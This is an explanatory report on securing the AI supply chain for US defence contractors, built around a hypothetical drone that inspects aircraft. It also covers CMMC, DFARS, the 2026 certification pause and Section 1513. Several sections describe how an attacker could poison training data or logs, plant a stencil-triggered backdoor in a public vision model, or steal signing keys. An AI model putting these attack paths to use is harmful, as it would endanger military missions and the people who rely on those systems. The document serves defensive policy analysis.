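# Security of the AI supply chain for defence contractors

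## The parts of a military AI system and how an attack travels between them

A military AI system combines parts from many makers. The model may come from a public website, the software from volunteers and companies in several countries, the training images from a government archive and the computing power from a commercial cloud. These parts, with the organisations that supply and maintain them, form the system's supply chain. An attacker who cannot get into a military base may still be able to affect a military mission through one of these suppliers.

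US procurement rules define supply chain risk broadly, as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise ..." a national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance, in order to spy on the system, deny its use or degrade it. The definition appears in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memorandum from the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War to the buying offices of the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War.

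### The inspection drone

Suppose an Air Force unit wants a drone that photographs parked aircraft and marks corrosion, cracks and missing seals, and it hires a contractor to build one. The contractor's engineers first download an open-weight vision model. The developer of such a model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. This model can recognise everyday objects but was trained on few images of aircraft skin, so the engineers fine-tune it on computers rented from a cloud company. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of images, here controlled photographs of damaged aircraft. The engineers test the result, compress it to fit the drone's small computer, and install it. After each flight, the drone's logs return to the cloud with the pictures, the model's findings and the mechanics' corrections, and the engineers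 use them to retrain the model.

Real systems look much like this. *307th Bomb Wing jets get innovative treatment* (Daigle) describes a demonstration on B-52 bombers in which a Near Earth Autonomy drone sent hundreds of photographs over a SEMPRE network to Boeing's damage-detection software. A smaller Skydio drone kept its pictures on a memory card that operators could load into the software without any network. In C4ISRNET's *Autonomous drones may help Air Force slash aircraft inspection times* (2023), a Boeing executive had already described sending pictures live to a cloud environment for analysis. According to *Autonomous Inspection* (Ransick, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), Boeing and its partner were offering the service to the Pentagon by May 2026 for use at home stations and on deployment.

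The prime contractor is the firm that signs the contract with the government, and a subcontractor is a firm that the prime hires for part of the work, such as the drone's manufacturer. The government has no contract with the subcontractor, so it has to impose its requirements through clauses that the prime must copy into its own agreements. A standard Pentagon clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), obliges a contractor to secure every unclassified system of its own that handles certain government information, and to put the same clause into any subcontract whose work involves that information. The clause does not bind the volunteers who maintain a free software library, because they sign no subcontract.

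Much of this information is controlled unclassified information (CUI). The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines it as information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. CUI excludes classified information and any material in a company's own systems that did not come from the government or from work for it. In the example, the photographs of damaged aircraft are CUI, but the downloaded weights are not. Whether the fine-tuned weights are CUI is debatable, because the photographs were used to train them.

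Before the drone can be used, it needs both a signed contract and an authorisation to operate from a senior official. *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a management decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk to missions, assets and people, based on an agreed set of security controls. The official accepts the risk of a system with a stated boundary. A part outside that boundary may still affect the mission, but the official may have seen no evidence about it.

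### Ten parts and who holds them

A military AI system can be divided into parts in several ways. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) uses five categories: models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, uses four. These categories are too coarse for a contract, because parts in the same category often have different owners. The inspection drone has ten parts worth separating.

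The chain starts at the model repository, where the engineers download the vision model. A company such as Hugging Face runs the site, an outside developer uploads the files, and the contractor controls neither. The weights are public, so an attacker has more to gain from altering them than from stealing them. An attacker can retrain a popular model to misbehave and upload it under a near-identical name. Some file formats also run code when a user loads them, so an attacker can hide a program in the model file. Deleting the model would only delay a contractor who had kept a copy.

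Training, testing and the drone's own program all depend on software packages, which are ready-made libraries maintained by companies or volunteers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines a stack of 48 open-source projects in production use. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, but the total rose to 11,508, with roughly 392 million lines of code, once the packages' own dependencies were included. A malicious package acts with the permissions of whatever program loads it. It can read the aircraft photographs, copy passwords or change the training code. Early in 2026, attackers used a backdoored release of one AI library, LiteLLM, to steal cloud credentials.

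The model's original developer assembled the first of two training datasets, probably from public images, and the contractor may never see it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that large public datasets are sometimes spread over many servers, so whoever controls one server can feed altered images into training. The government supplies the second dataset, the damage photographs, and the contractor or a hired labelling firm marks the faults in them. An attacker with access to either dataset could carry out data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to make the model behave as the attacker wishes. For example, the attacker might label corroded panels as sound whenever a certain stencil appears beside them. This would create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the chosen trigger, here the stencil, is present. An adversary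 who stole the photographs would also learn where the aircraft tend to fail.

The training environment is the set of rented machines on which fine-tuning runs. The contractor's engineers control the software, and the cloud company controls the hardware. The fine-tuned weights first exist here, so it is an obvious place to steal them. Long training runs save interim copies of the model, called checkpoints. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider could alter a recent checkpoint and then force a restart. Training would resume from the altered weights. An attacker who wanted only to cause delay could delete the checkpoints.

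In the test environment, the contractor, the government or an independent laboratory runs the model on images it was not trained on. An attacker who steals these images learns which faults the tests do not cover, and one who alters the images or the scores can get a bad model approved. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of joint guidance from eight national agencies, warns that a comparison against reference data is worthless if someone has poisoned the reference data too. It also advises testing every new version before use.

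The engineers in the drone example break that advice in a common way, by compressing the model after they test it. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that quantisation produces a new file with the old model's name but different numerical behaviour, and that it can reduce accuracy in cases near the boundary between two answers. A faint crack is such a case. An attacker could also tamper with the conversion software. Unless the engineers test again after compression, the drone will use a model that nobody has tested.

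Between these steps, the photographs, checkpoints and finished weights all sit in data stores. Different teams typically handle each stage and pass files to one another through these stores, so anyone with write permission, which the contractor's administrators usually grant, can change what the next team receives. Organisations often keep training data in one place to make retrieval efficient, which also makes it easier to steal. An attacker who encrypted the files for ransom would halt the whole project.

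Logs attract less attention than weights, though they can be just as sensitive. The contractor collects them, and the unit's mechanics write part of their content. In Daigle's account, a Northrop Grumman manager worried about unfriendly forces finding out that a B-52 could not fly, and a stolen inspection log would show them this. If an attacker alters the logs to mark real cracks as false alarms, those false labels will be used as correct ones the next time the model is retrained. Deleting logs can hide an earlier intrusion.

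Several other parts of the system depend on the cloud service. The provider runs the buildings, machines and administrative software, while the contractor sets up accounts and permissions. The eight agencies warn in joint guidance that dividing control this way can leave responsibilities unclear, with gaps that neither side covers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) dates the current text to March 2026 and lists the US National Security Agency among the signatories. One stolen administrator's account could expose the training environment, the test environment, the data stores and the logs together, and an outage would stop all of them.

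New versions of the model reach the drones through an update channel, which consists of a server and a set of cryptographic keys that the contractor or the drone's manufacturer holds. The most valuable target is the signing key, which marks a file as genuine, because an attacker who steals it can send the drones any model. An attacker who blocks the channel keeps the drones flying with faults that engineers have already fixed in a newer version.

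The last part is the drone, an edge device that runs the model in the field, away from the data centre. The manufacturer builds it and an Air Force unit keeps it, perhaps in a hangar abroad. An attacker who gets hold of one can try to copy or replace the weights in its storage, or may take the memory card. A cruder attack is to jam or break the drone, which mechanics then have to work on again.

### Why the parts form one attack surface

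An attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker could enter a system, alter it or take something from it. The ten parts have different owners but share one attack surface, because each part tends to accept what the part before it delivers.

There is good evidence that ordinary developers use public models without checking where they came from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) across more than 5,000 projects. The models were also the basis for 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in over 1,200 deployed applications. A single text classifier, flagged because its file format can run code on loading, had 24 derivatives. The researchers found no step that verified a model's origin in the recurring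 code patterns around the flagged names.

A scanner's flag is a warning about a file and does not prove that anyone attacked it, and a model's name in a project's code does not prove that the model ever ran. Hobbyists on a public site also differ from defence contractors, but the mechanism is the same for both. A contractor who downloads a base model inherits any problems introduced earlier unless somebody checks for them.

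Cesarano and Monperrus stress that the path from data to deployment is not a straight line, because logs and user feedback also go back into training. The directed graph below shows movement in both directions. An arrow from one part to another means that the second accepts something from the first.

```
model repository ----+
                     |
software packages ---+--> training --> test --> update channel --> drone
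                     |                                               |
datasets --> data stores <------------------ logs <------------------+
```

For readability, the sketch doesn't show that software packages are also used in the test environment and the drone, or that the cloud service hosts training, testing, the data stores and the logs.

An attack can travel from a published model to a deployed drone without the attacker accessing any contractor or government system. For example, an attacker publishes a vision model with a backdoor that makes it ignore corrosion near a certain kind of stencil. The contractor's engineers download the model and fine-tune it on aircraft photographs. The backdoor may not survive fine-tuning. If it does, the model still passes testing because the test images contain no stencil of that kind. The engineers then compress the model and send it through the update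 channel with a genuine signature, and the drone reports corroded panels near the stencil as sound.

The other path starts in the field, where someone who has an hour alone with one drone edits its stored records so that a particular kind of crack repeatedly appears as a false alarm. The logs go to the data stores, and at the next retraining the model learns to ignore such cracks. The update channel then carries the new weights to every drone in the fleet. This works only if there are enough false records to change the model and the engineers fail to notice them. If it does work, an attacker with access to one drone can influence the whole fleet without involving any outside supplier.

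In the graph, training, testing, the update channel, the drone, the logs and the data stores form a loop, so material from any one of them can eventually reach the other five. The repository, the packages and the datasets are outside the loop and feed into it. A boundary drawn around the drone alone therefore still lets in updates, which can carry material from every component upstream.

### How the chances add up

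A little arithmetic shows why the number of links matters. Let p be the chance that an attacker breaks any one link in a year. That link holds with probability 1 − p. If the links fail independently of one another, all n of them hold with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance that at least one breaks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of ten links has a 1% chance of breaking, the chance that all hold is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one breaks is about 9.6%. These figures are invented, only to show that a chain can look unsafe even when each of its links looks safe. A longer chain can carry a similar risk even if each link is much less likely to break. With 11,508 software packages and an equally invented chance of one in 100,000 for each, the chance of at least one break would be about 10.9%.

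The links in a system may not break independently, because they can share a cause. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, uses the term common-mode exposure for a similar problem across systems, where one upstream compromise affects many systems that rely on the same model, library or update channel. Suppose that a single administrator's password guards all ten links, and that the attacker has a 1% chance of getting it. The chance of at least one break is then only 1%, well below the 9.6% given by the formula. But the chance that all ten break together is also 1%, compared with one in a hundred billion billion if they were independent. A contractor who relied on the formula would overestimate the chance of any break and badly underestimate the chance of many breaks at once.

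Real attackers also learn as they go and try the weakest link first, so one neglected link matters more than the average. If one of the ten links has a 20% chance of failure and the other nine have a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 27%. A first success often makes the next one easier, as when a malicious package steals the password to the data stores. The formula also gives the chance that a link breaks, which differs from the chance that a mission fails. For example, a stolen log may endanger an aircraft next month without affecting any of today's inspections.

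### What remains in dispute

This leaves two questions unsettled in US procurement. The first is which of the ten parts belong inside the security boundary, the line around the components that a contract or authorisation requires someone to protect and give evidence about. The second is how a contractor can prove to the government how a model was designed, trained and tested, when much of that work took place on other people's computers and some of it before the contractor knew the model existed.

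There are four competing views on where to draw the boundary. The first is that protection should follow the government's information, which would include the aircraft photographs and every system that handles them but exclude the public repository. The second is to include every part of the AI life cycle, as a statutory list of AI components does, because an attacker can use any of them. The third, more practical view is to authorise the deployed system, drone and cloud together, and assess the model as one component of it. The fourth is based less on the parts than on the people behind them, especially who controls the supplier and who can change the model after delivery.

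## The view that protection should follow the government's information

On the first view, a part of an AI system belongs inside the security boundary if it stores, processes or transmits controlled unclassified information (CUI), or if it protects a part that does. The same test applies to a model, a database or a laptop. A contract clause, a security standard and a certification scheme already apply this rule to US defence contractors.

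### The clause, the standard and the certificate

The clause is 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the general procurement rules. It sets out how to safeguard covered defense information, and primes must copy it into their subcontracts. Covered defense information is, roughly, CUI that the government supplies for a contract or that the contractor collects or creates while performing it. It therefore includes both the archive photographs that the Air Force hands over at the start and the pictures that a drone takes next month. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting this information must report it within 72 hours and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the Pentagon can examine them.

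For security measures, the clause refers contractors to a NIST standard called SP 800-171. Revision 2, the version the Pentagon enforces, contains 110 requirements in 14 families, which range from access control and staff training to encryption and incident response. A contractor scores itself by starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, so the score can fall well below zero.

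For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word for their compliance. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that all ten research contractors the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed in 2022 violated the NIST standards. To address this reliance on contractors' word, the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Level 1 requires basic precautions from firms that hold only non-public contract material. Level 2 applies to firms that handle CUI and requires the whole of SP 800-171. Level 3, for programmes that sophisticated attackers are likely to target, adds 24 requirements from a companion standard, SP 800-172, and a government assessment.

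A Level 2 contract may let the contractor assess itself or require an accredited outside assessor, who reads the company's records, interviews its staff and tests some of its security measures. Either way, a senior company official must affirm compliance every year. The contractor may postpone only a narrow set of requirements. Ramish and Prince (2026) note in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that it then has 180 days to meet them.

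A separate paragraph of the DFARS clause sets the rules for cloud companies. A contractor that puts covered information on a commercial cloud must ensure that the provider meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The provider must also follow the clause's terms on reporting incidents and preserving evidence. The paragraph covers only a contractor's own use of a cloud. If the contractor ran the inspection service on the government's behalf, other Pentagon cloud rules would apply, and CMMC would not.

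### Drawing the line around the inspection drone

The CMMC regulation sorts a contractor's equipment into five categories for a Level 2 assessment (32 CFR 170.19).

| Category | What belongs in it | What an assessor examines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI asset | Anything that stores, processes or transmits CUI | All Level 2 requirements | The image store |
| Security protection asset | Anything that provides a security function for the assessed systems | The requirements relevant to that function | The server that checks logins |
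| Contractor risk managed asset | Equipment that could handle CUI, though company policy keeps CUI off it | The written security plan, with a limited check if the plan raises doubts | An office laptop on the same network |
| Specialized asset | Equipment that can handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure, such as industrial controls and test equipment | The written security plan | A drone kept for testing |
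| Out-of-scope asset | Equipment that cannot handle CUI, protects nothing that does, and has no open connection to CUI assets | Nothing | A separate computer for downloading public models |

The contractor applies the categories by tracing where the photographs go. The Air Force supplies them and the engineers load them into the image store, which makes the store a CUI asset. The training environment uses the photographs for fine-tuning, the test environment holds others that the engineers kept back, and the logs add new ones after each flight, so all three are CUI assets too. Because they run on a rented cloud, the contractor has to show that the provider meets the FedRAMP requirement. If a labelling firm marks cracks on its own computers, the contractor must pass the DFARS clause down to it, and the firm must draw its own boundary.

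The contractor then adds whatever protects these systems, such as the login server, the firewall and the intrusion detection software. An assessor would check how the login server identifies users but would not apply requirements unrelated to logins.

Much of the upstream supply chain falls outside the clause. The public repository, the base model's developer and whoever assembled the developer's training data never receive an Air Force photograph. A manufacturer that sells the contractor an ordinary commercial drone and sees none of the pictures is also not covered, because the clause does not extend to purchases made up solely of commercial off-the-shelf items.

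The base model enters the assessment boundary when an engineer copies it into the training environment. The computer that now holds it must meet all 110 requirements, but the file is still public, and the assessment does not cover its history before the download. An assessor could therefore examine the computer thoroughly without learning who made the model. The software packages are also public, and their history before download is also outside the assessment.

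The update channel is harder to classify, because it carries weights and not photographs. If the fine-tuned weights count as CUI, which is disputed, the update server is a CUI asset. If they don't, the contractor could cut the server off from the training environment and argue that the server is out of scope, even though it holds the signing key. A drone that the contractor keeps for testing is probably a specialized asset, but one it has delivered is part of the Air Force's equipment, and that drone's security depends on the Air Force's authorisation to operate.

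### What the rule does well, and what it misses

The main attraction of this view is that a contractor can find out what it has to do. It can trace where the photographs go, draw the boundary on a network diagram and compare each system inside with a published list. An assessor can then repeat these steps and score the contractor. No comparable list exists for judging whether training data from an unknown source was clean. Contracts also already impose this duty, and Congress has told the Pentagon to build its AI security framework on existing schemes such as CMMC.

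Tying protection to the government's information also places the duty on someone who can carry it out. A contractor can lock down its own image store but has no authority over a public website or a volunteer in another country. The contractor can also limit its costs by keeping all CUI in one small set of systems, separate from the rest of the company.

The regime is meant to prevent a kind of theft that has already happened. *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026) describes Russian state-sponsored attackers who stayed in contractors' networks for months and took development timelines and details of military technology. In the drone project, similar attackers would want the damage photographs, and this rule covers every contractor system that holds them.

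In practice the line is less clear than the rule suggests, because it depends on officials marking information correctly. The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer acknowledged that feedback had identified "inconsistent" marking as a source of friction (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). CSIS adds that excessive marking pulls unnecessary systems and employees into the assessment. If an Air Force office marked every file in the drone project as CUI, including a public maintenance manual, the contractor's boundary would grow without any gain in security. Prime contractors widen it further when they demand Level 2 from small suppliers that have no CUI, in case they later share some with those suppliers.

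A deeper objection is that NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of CUI. It took its much larger catalogue of controls for federal systems and dropped those that did not bear directly on confidentiality. One of the dropped controls calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. For a public vision model, that control matters most because the main danger is tampering. A contractor could get the maximum score of 110 and still install a base model that carries the stencil backdoor.

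Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar complaint about factories at a September 2026 conference. Harper reports that Davies said CMMC was all about data and did nothing to make a manufacturing line resilient. The gap is much the same for AI models, though Davies was not discussing them, because someone can sabotage a machine tool or a model without reading any protected documents.

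Defenders of the existing regime can reply that SP 800-171 contains more than secrecy measures. Revision 2 requires contractors to keep an inventory and a baseline configuration of their systems, review, approve and log changes, and analyse the security effects of each change before making it. They must also restrict which programs can run, guard against malicious code, and scan files from outside as they arrive. In the drone project, these measures would make it harder for an intruder to swap the weights after the download. A scan might also catch a program hidden in the model file.

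This reply works well for changes made on the contractor's machines, but it is much weaker for changes made before the model was downloaded. An ordinary malware scanner cannot recognise a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is not a program, and a change log that begins on the day of the download will not show earlier tampering. It is also unclear whether an inventory of "software" has to include weights.

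Level 3 adds further requirements, including verifying the integrity of critical software with cryptographic signatures or trusted hardware, and assessing supply chain risks. Revision 3 of SP 800-171 also adds a family of requirements on supply chain risk, but the Pentagon has not yet adopted it for CMMC. These additions would oblige a contractor to consider where a component came from, and they show that the regime could grow in that direction, but they include no test for a backdoor in a model. For now, a Level 2 contractor has a strong duty to protect a model after it arrives but very little obligation to check what happened to it earlier.

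### The cost dispute and the suspension

The Pentagon had planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and allowed contractors to assess themselves. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessment a condition of winning many contracts that involve CUI, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026.

The official announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defence work. It stopped the move to Phase II and all later milestones, and gave a new task force 60 days to review the programme. Self-assessment stayed in place, as did the DFARS clause and Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which the department said it would enforce partly through selected government-led assessments. A companion memorandum, which Ramish and Prince summarise, told officials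 to remove the outside-assessment requirements from current solicitations and, at the next suitable modification, from existing contracts. It also barred waivers during the review.

Ramish and Prince distinguish two changes that CMMC made to the older system. It required contractors to implement nearly every control, and it sent someone to check that they had. The suspension removed most of the checking but left the stricter standard in force.

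How much this saves depends on which costs are counted. CSIS cites a Pentagon estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2, of which roughly $31,000 goes to the assessor and the rest covers preparation and staff time. That figure excludes the cost of the NIST controls, on the assumption that the company already has them in place, as its contracts have required since 2017. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that supported the suspension, included the controls and estimated much higher costs, which McLaughlin and Rishikof give as about $593,800 for a small firm that needs outside assessment and $388,600 for one that may assess itself. On these figures, dropping the outside assessor would cut the firm's costs by about $205,000, or 35%.

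The Pentagon also gave a practical reason in the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), where Davies said there were too few assessors to finish the work by November. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, warned that the Pentagon had not shown this workforce could meet demand.

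McLaughlin and Rishikof dispute the shortage. New Level 2 certificates rose from 123 a month in November 2025 to 279 in June 2026. By their estimate, assessors working at half of their available capacity could have issued about 2,939 certificates over those months, but issued only 1,666. This is good evidence that assessors had time to spare, but weaker evidence that they could have met full demand. According to the same article, assessors at half capacity could complete just over 400 assessments a month by the end of the period. A certificate generally lasts three years, so that rate would keep about 14,400 companies certified. The Pentagon has spoken of roughly 100,000 that need assessment. Not all of them would have needed a certificate in November, but the later phases would have required far more assessors.

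Contractors sent the task force more than 1,100 responses. Davies said these ran to over 10,000 pages and that more than half supported the pause and some reform. The assessors wanted to know how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules. Respondents chose to take part, so the majority view may not represent the whole industry.

Their complaints are more informative than the vote. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's blog post, relays a Federal News Network investigation of internal summaries covering 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information needed protection. Some complained about assessors' fees. Most of these problems would remain even if outside assessments never resumed. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings,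 2026) reports that the universities' technology association asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts.

Others thought the pause was a mistake. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard. McLaughlin and Rishikof object partly on legal grounds. The Pentagon made the CMMC rules through public notice and comment, and they contend that it cannot remove requirements from existing contracts by memorandum. They concede that it has a stronger case for only slowing the timetable.

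By late October the task force had set out options that included clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes, a move to Revision 3 and a narrower restart of Phase II. Hive Systems stresses that none of these changes had been approved. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued over the pause in December, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking. As of December 2026, the duty to protect CUI still applies in full, but for most contractors the evidence of compliance is their own statement that they comply.

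### When a contractor's own word is false

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. A private whistleblower, often an employee, can bring the case and keep part of the proceeds.

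A security score becomes part of such a case through the contract. The contractor posts its score in a Pentagon database, a company official affirms compliance, and the contractor sends invoices. If the statement was knowingly false and compliance mattered to the government's decision to pay, those invoices may be false claims, even if no attacker got in. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites recent settlements by MORSE Corp for $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation for $875,000.

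MORSE, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but MORSE did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government served a subpoena. The company also acknowledged that it had used an outside firm to host its email without ensuring that the firm met the FedRAMP requirement. The government alleged that Georgia Tech's reported score of 98 was for a fictitious campus-wide system, not a real system that would handle covered information. Georgia Tech settled without a finding of liability. The allegation shows that a contractor can face legal claims over which systems its score covers, as well as over the security of those systems.

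Ramish and Prince expect the suspension to increase this risk, because there is no longer an outside assessor to catch an inflated score before an official affirms it. The threat of a lawsuit gives contractors a good reason to be honest about the 110 requirements, but it does much less about the risks those requirements leave out. A contractor that scored itself accurately but unknowingly shipped a backdoored public model would have made no false statement about its compliance.

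## The view that every part of the AI life cycle belongs inside

A contractor could protect every Air Force photograph and still deliver a drone with a poisoned model. On the life-cycle view, the boundary should therefore include everything used to make and run the AI system, whether or not it contains government information. The US Congress adopted a version of this view in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025.

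### What Section 1513 requires

In Section 1513, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for "covered" AI technology. The Pentagon must then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework. Until it does, contractors have nothing specific to comply with under Section 1513.

Covered technology means any AI or machine learning system that the Pentagon acquires, together with "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". Congress listed five kinds of component:

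- source code
- the trained system's numerical parameters, including its weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it
- data used in its development
- software used to evaluate its trustworthiness, during development or deployment

The word "including" comes before this list, so other components can count too. A covered entity is any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon.

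The framework has to address insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its requirements must be proportional to the risk that theft of the technology or tampering with it would pose to national security or foreign policy. Tampering is the important addition, because SP 800-171 is mainly about confidentiality. Under Section 1513, a public vision model can need protection even though it contains no secrets.

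Congress requires the framework, as far as feasible, to draw on NIST's Special Publication 800 series and extend existing schemes such as CMMC, whose next phase the Pentagon has since suspended. NIST is already writing AI "overlays", which adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI systems. One of them is for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, such as the drone contractor.

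In a January 2026 outline of that overlay, NIST assumed that the organisation had already implemented the catalogue's moderate baseline. Because SP 800-171 leaves out part of that baseline, a contractor with a perfect CMMC Level 2 score may lack some of the controls the overlay depends on. If the Pentagon extended CMMC in this way, it would have to restore the missing controls before adding AI requirements.

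### How strict the top tier might be

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". In US law, these are systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and other critical missions, and systems that hold classified information. Their protection varies widely, so the phrase does not set a single standard. It is also unclear which attackers Congress had in mind. A heading refers to highly capable attackers, but the paragraph under it describes only highly capable AI systems that attackers might want.

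*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), had already proposed a scale based on the attacker. It has five security levels for the weights of frontier models, meaning the most advanced models of their time. The lowest level, SL1, is meant to stop amateurs. Each higher level includes all the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Outside standards listed |
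|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Encrypted transfers, outside security reviews | NIST's secure software framework |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme | SP 800-171; later CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security | FedRAMP High |
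| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

CMMC's highest level is one of dozens of entries at SL3 in the table. If Congress meant the top tier to withstand foreign intelligence services, the Pentagon would have to go well beyond CMMC, to something like SL4 or SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

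RAND considered only the theft or copying of weights, and noted that securing particular copies of public weights has no value. The scale is therefore a poor guide to protecting the drone's base model, where the danger is tampering.

The non-profit SL5 Task Force has tried to turn the top level into detailed requirements that also cover sabotage. Its March 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), presents them as an overlay on SP 800-53, which fits Congress's instruction to use NIST material. The weights must stay in enclaves, each inside a single guarded facility, on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there. Outside data must wait in an isolated area until both software and people have screened it. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, but it acknowledges that nobody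 can yet reliably detect malicious data from a sophisticated attacker. It is also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

The inspection drone could not meet this draft's requirements, because its model has to leave the facility to be used. The drone would presumably fall into a lower tier, since Congress asked for proportional requirements and reserved the strictest for the most capable systems. A frontier language model that helps plan operations is more likely to be in the top tier.

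Methods are harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, that an engineer can give away a valuable technique in a brief conversation. They identify 44 ways to steal such knowledge and propose five levels of protection, based on dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The top two levels could require limits on remote work, travel and communication. For the drone contractor, the valuable knowledge might be a way to train a model to spot faint cracks from very few photographs. A small firm whose engineers all work on the same model would struggle to divide that knowledge.

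### Testing the text on the inspection drone

Section 1513 defines the technology and, separately, who must protect it. A part can meet the first definition while the organisation that controls it falls outside the second. The table below applies Section 1513 literally to the ten parts, assuming the Air Force buys the whole inspection system.

| Part | Is it covered technology? | Is whoever controls it a covered entity? |
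|---|---|---|
| Model repository | The base weights probably are, but the website probably is not | Not without its own Pentagon agreement |
| Software packages | Probably | The contractor is, for its copies; the volunteers are not |
| Datasets | Yes, as development data | The contractor is; the base model's developer is not |
| Training environment | Probably | The contractor is |
| Test environment | The evaluation software is, and the test images probably are | The contractor is; an outside laboratory is only if it has a Pentagon agreement |
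| Data stores | Yes, where they hold weights or development data | The contractor is |
| Logs | Unclear until someone uses them for retraining | The contractor is |
| Cloud service | Probably, as part of development and deployment | Unclear if its only agreement is with the contractor |
| Update channel | Probably, as part of deployment | The contractor is; the drone's manufacturer may not be |
| Drone | Yes, at least its model and software | The contractor is until delivery; the Air Force is not |

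This view extends much further up the supply chain than the rule about government information. It can include the base weights, the public training images and the evaluation software, although none of them contains an Air Force photograph.

Logs are a borderline case because Congress did not list them. When the engineers retrain the model on the mechanics' corrections, the logs become data used in development and clearly count. Before that, a contractor could argue that they are only records of operations, and the government could reply that they are a component of the "deployment lifecycle". The answer matters even if nobody retrains the model, because the logs are themselves sensitive.

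The base model raises a bigger problem if its maker is a foreign company with no Pentagon contract. The weights probably meet the definition, but Section 1513 gives the Pentagon no way to make the company secure its computers or hand over its training records. The contractor is a covered entity, so the framework could require it to investigate the model's origin, test it more thoroughly or choose another one. Even then, the contractor would not know what happened on the maker's computers. Congress did not specify whether the contractor is responsible for problems it had no way to discover.

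The gap in coverage of subcontractors would be easier to close. A covered entity needs an agreement with the Pentagon, but the cloud company that hosts the model and the labelling firm that handles development data have their agreements with the prime contractor. Although Section 1513 does not explicitly require it to, the Pentagon could write a clause that primes must copy into their subcontracts, as it did for covered defense information.

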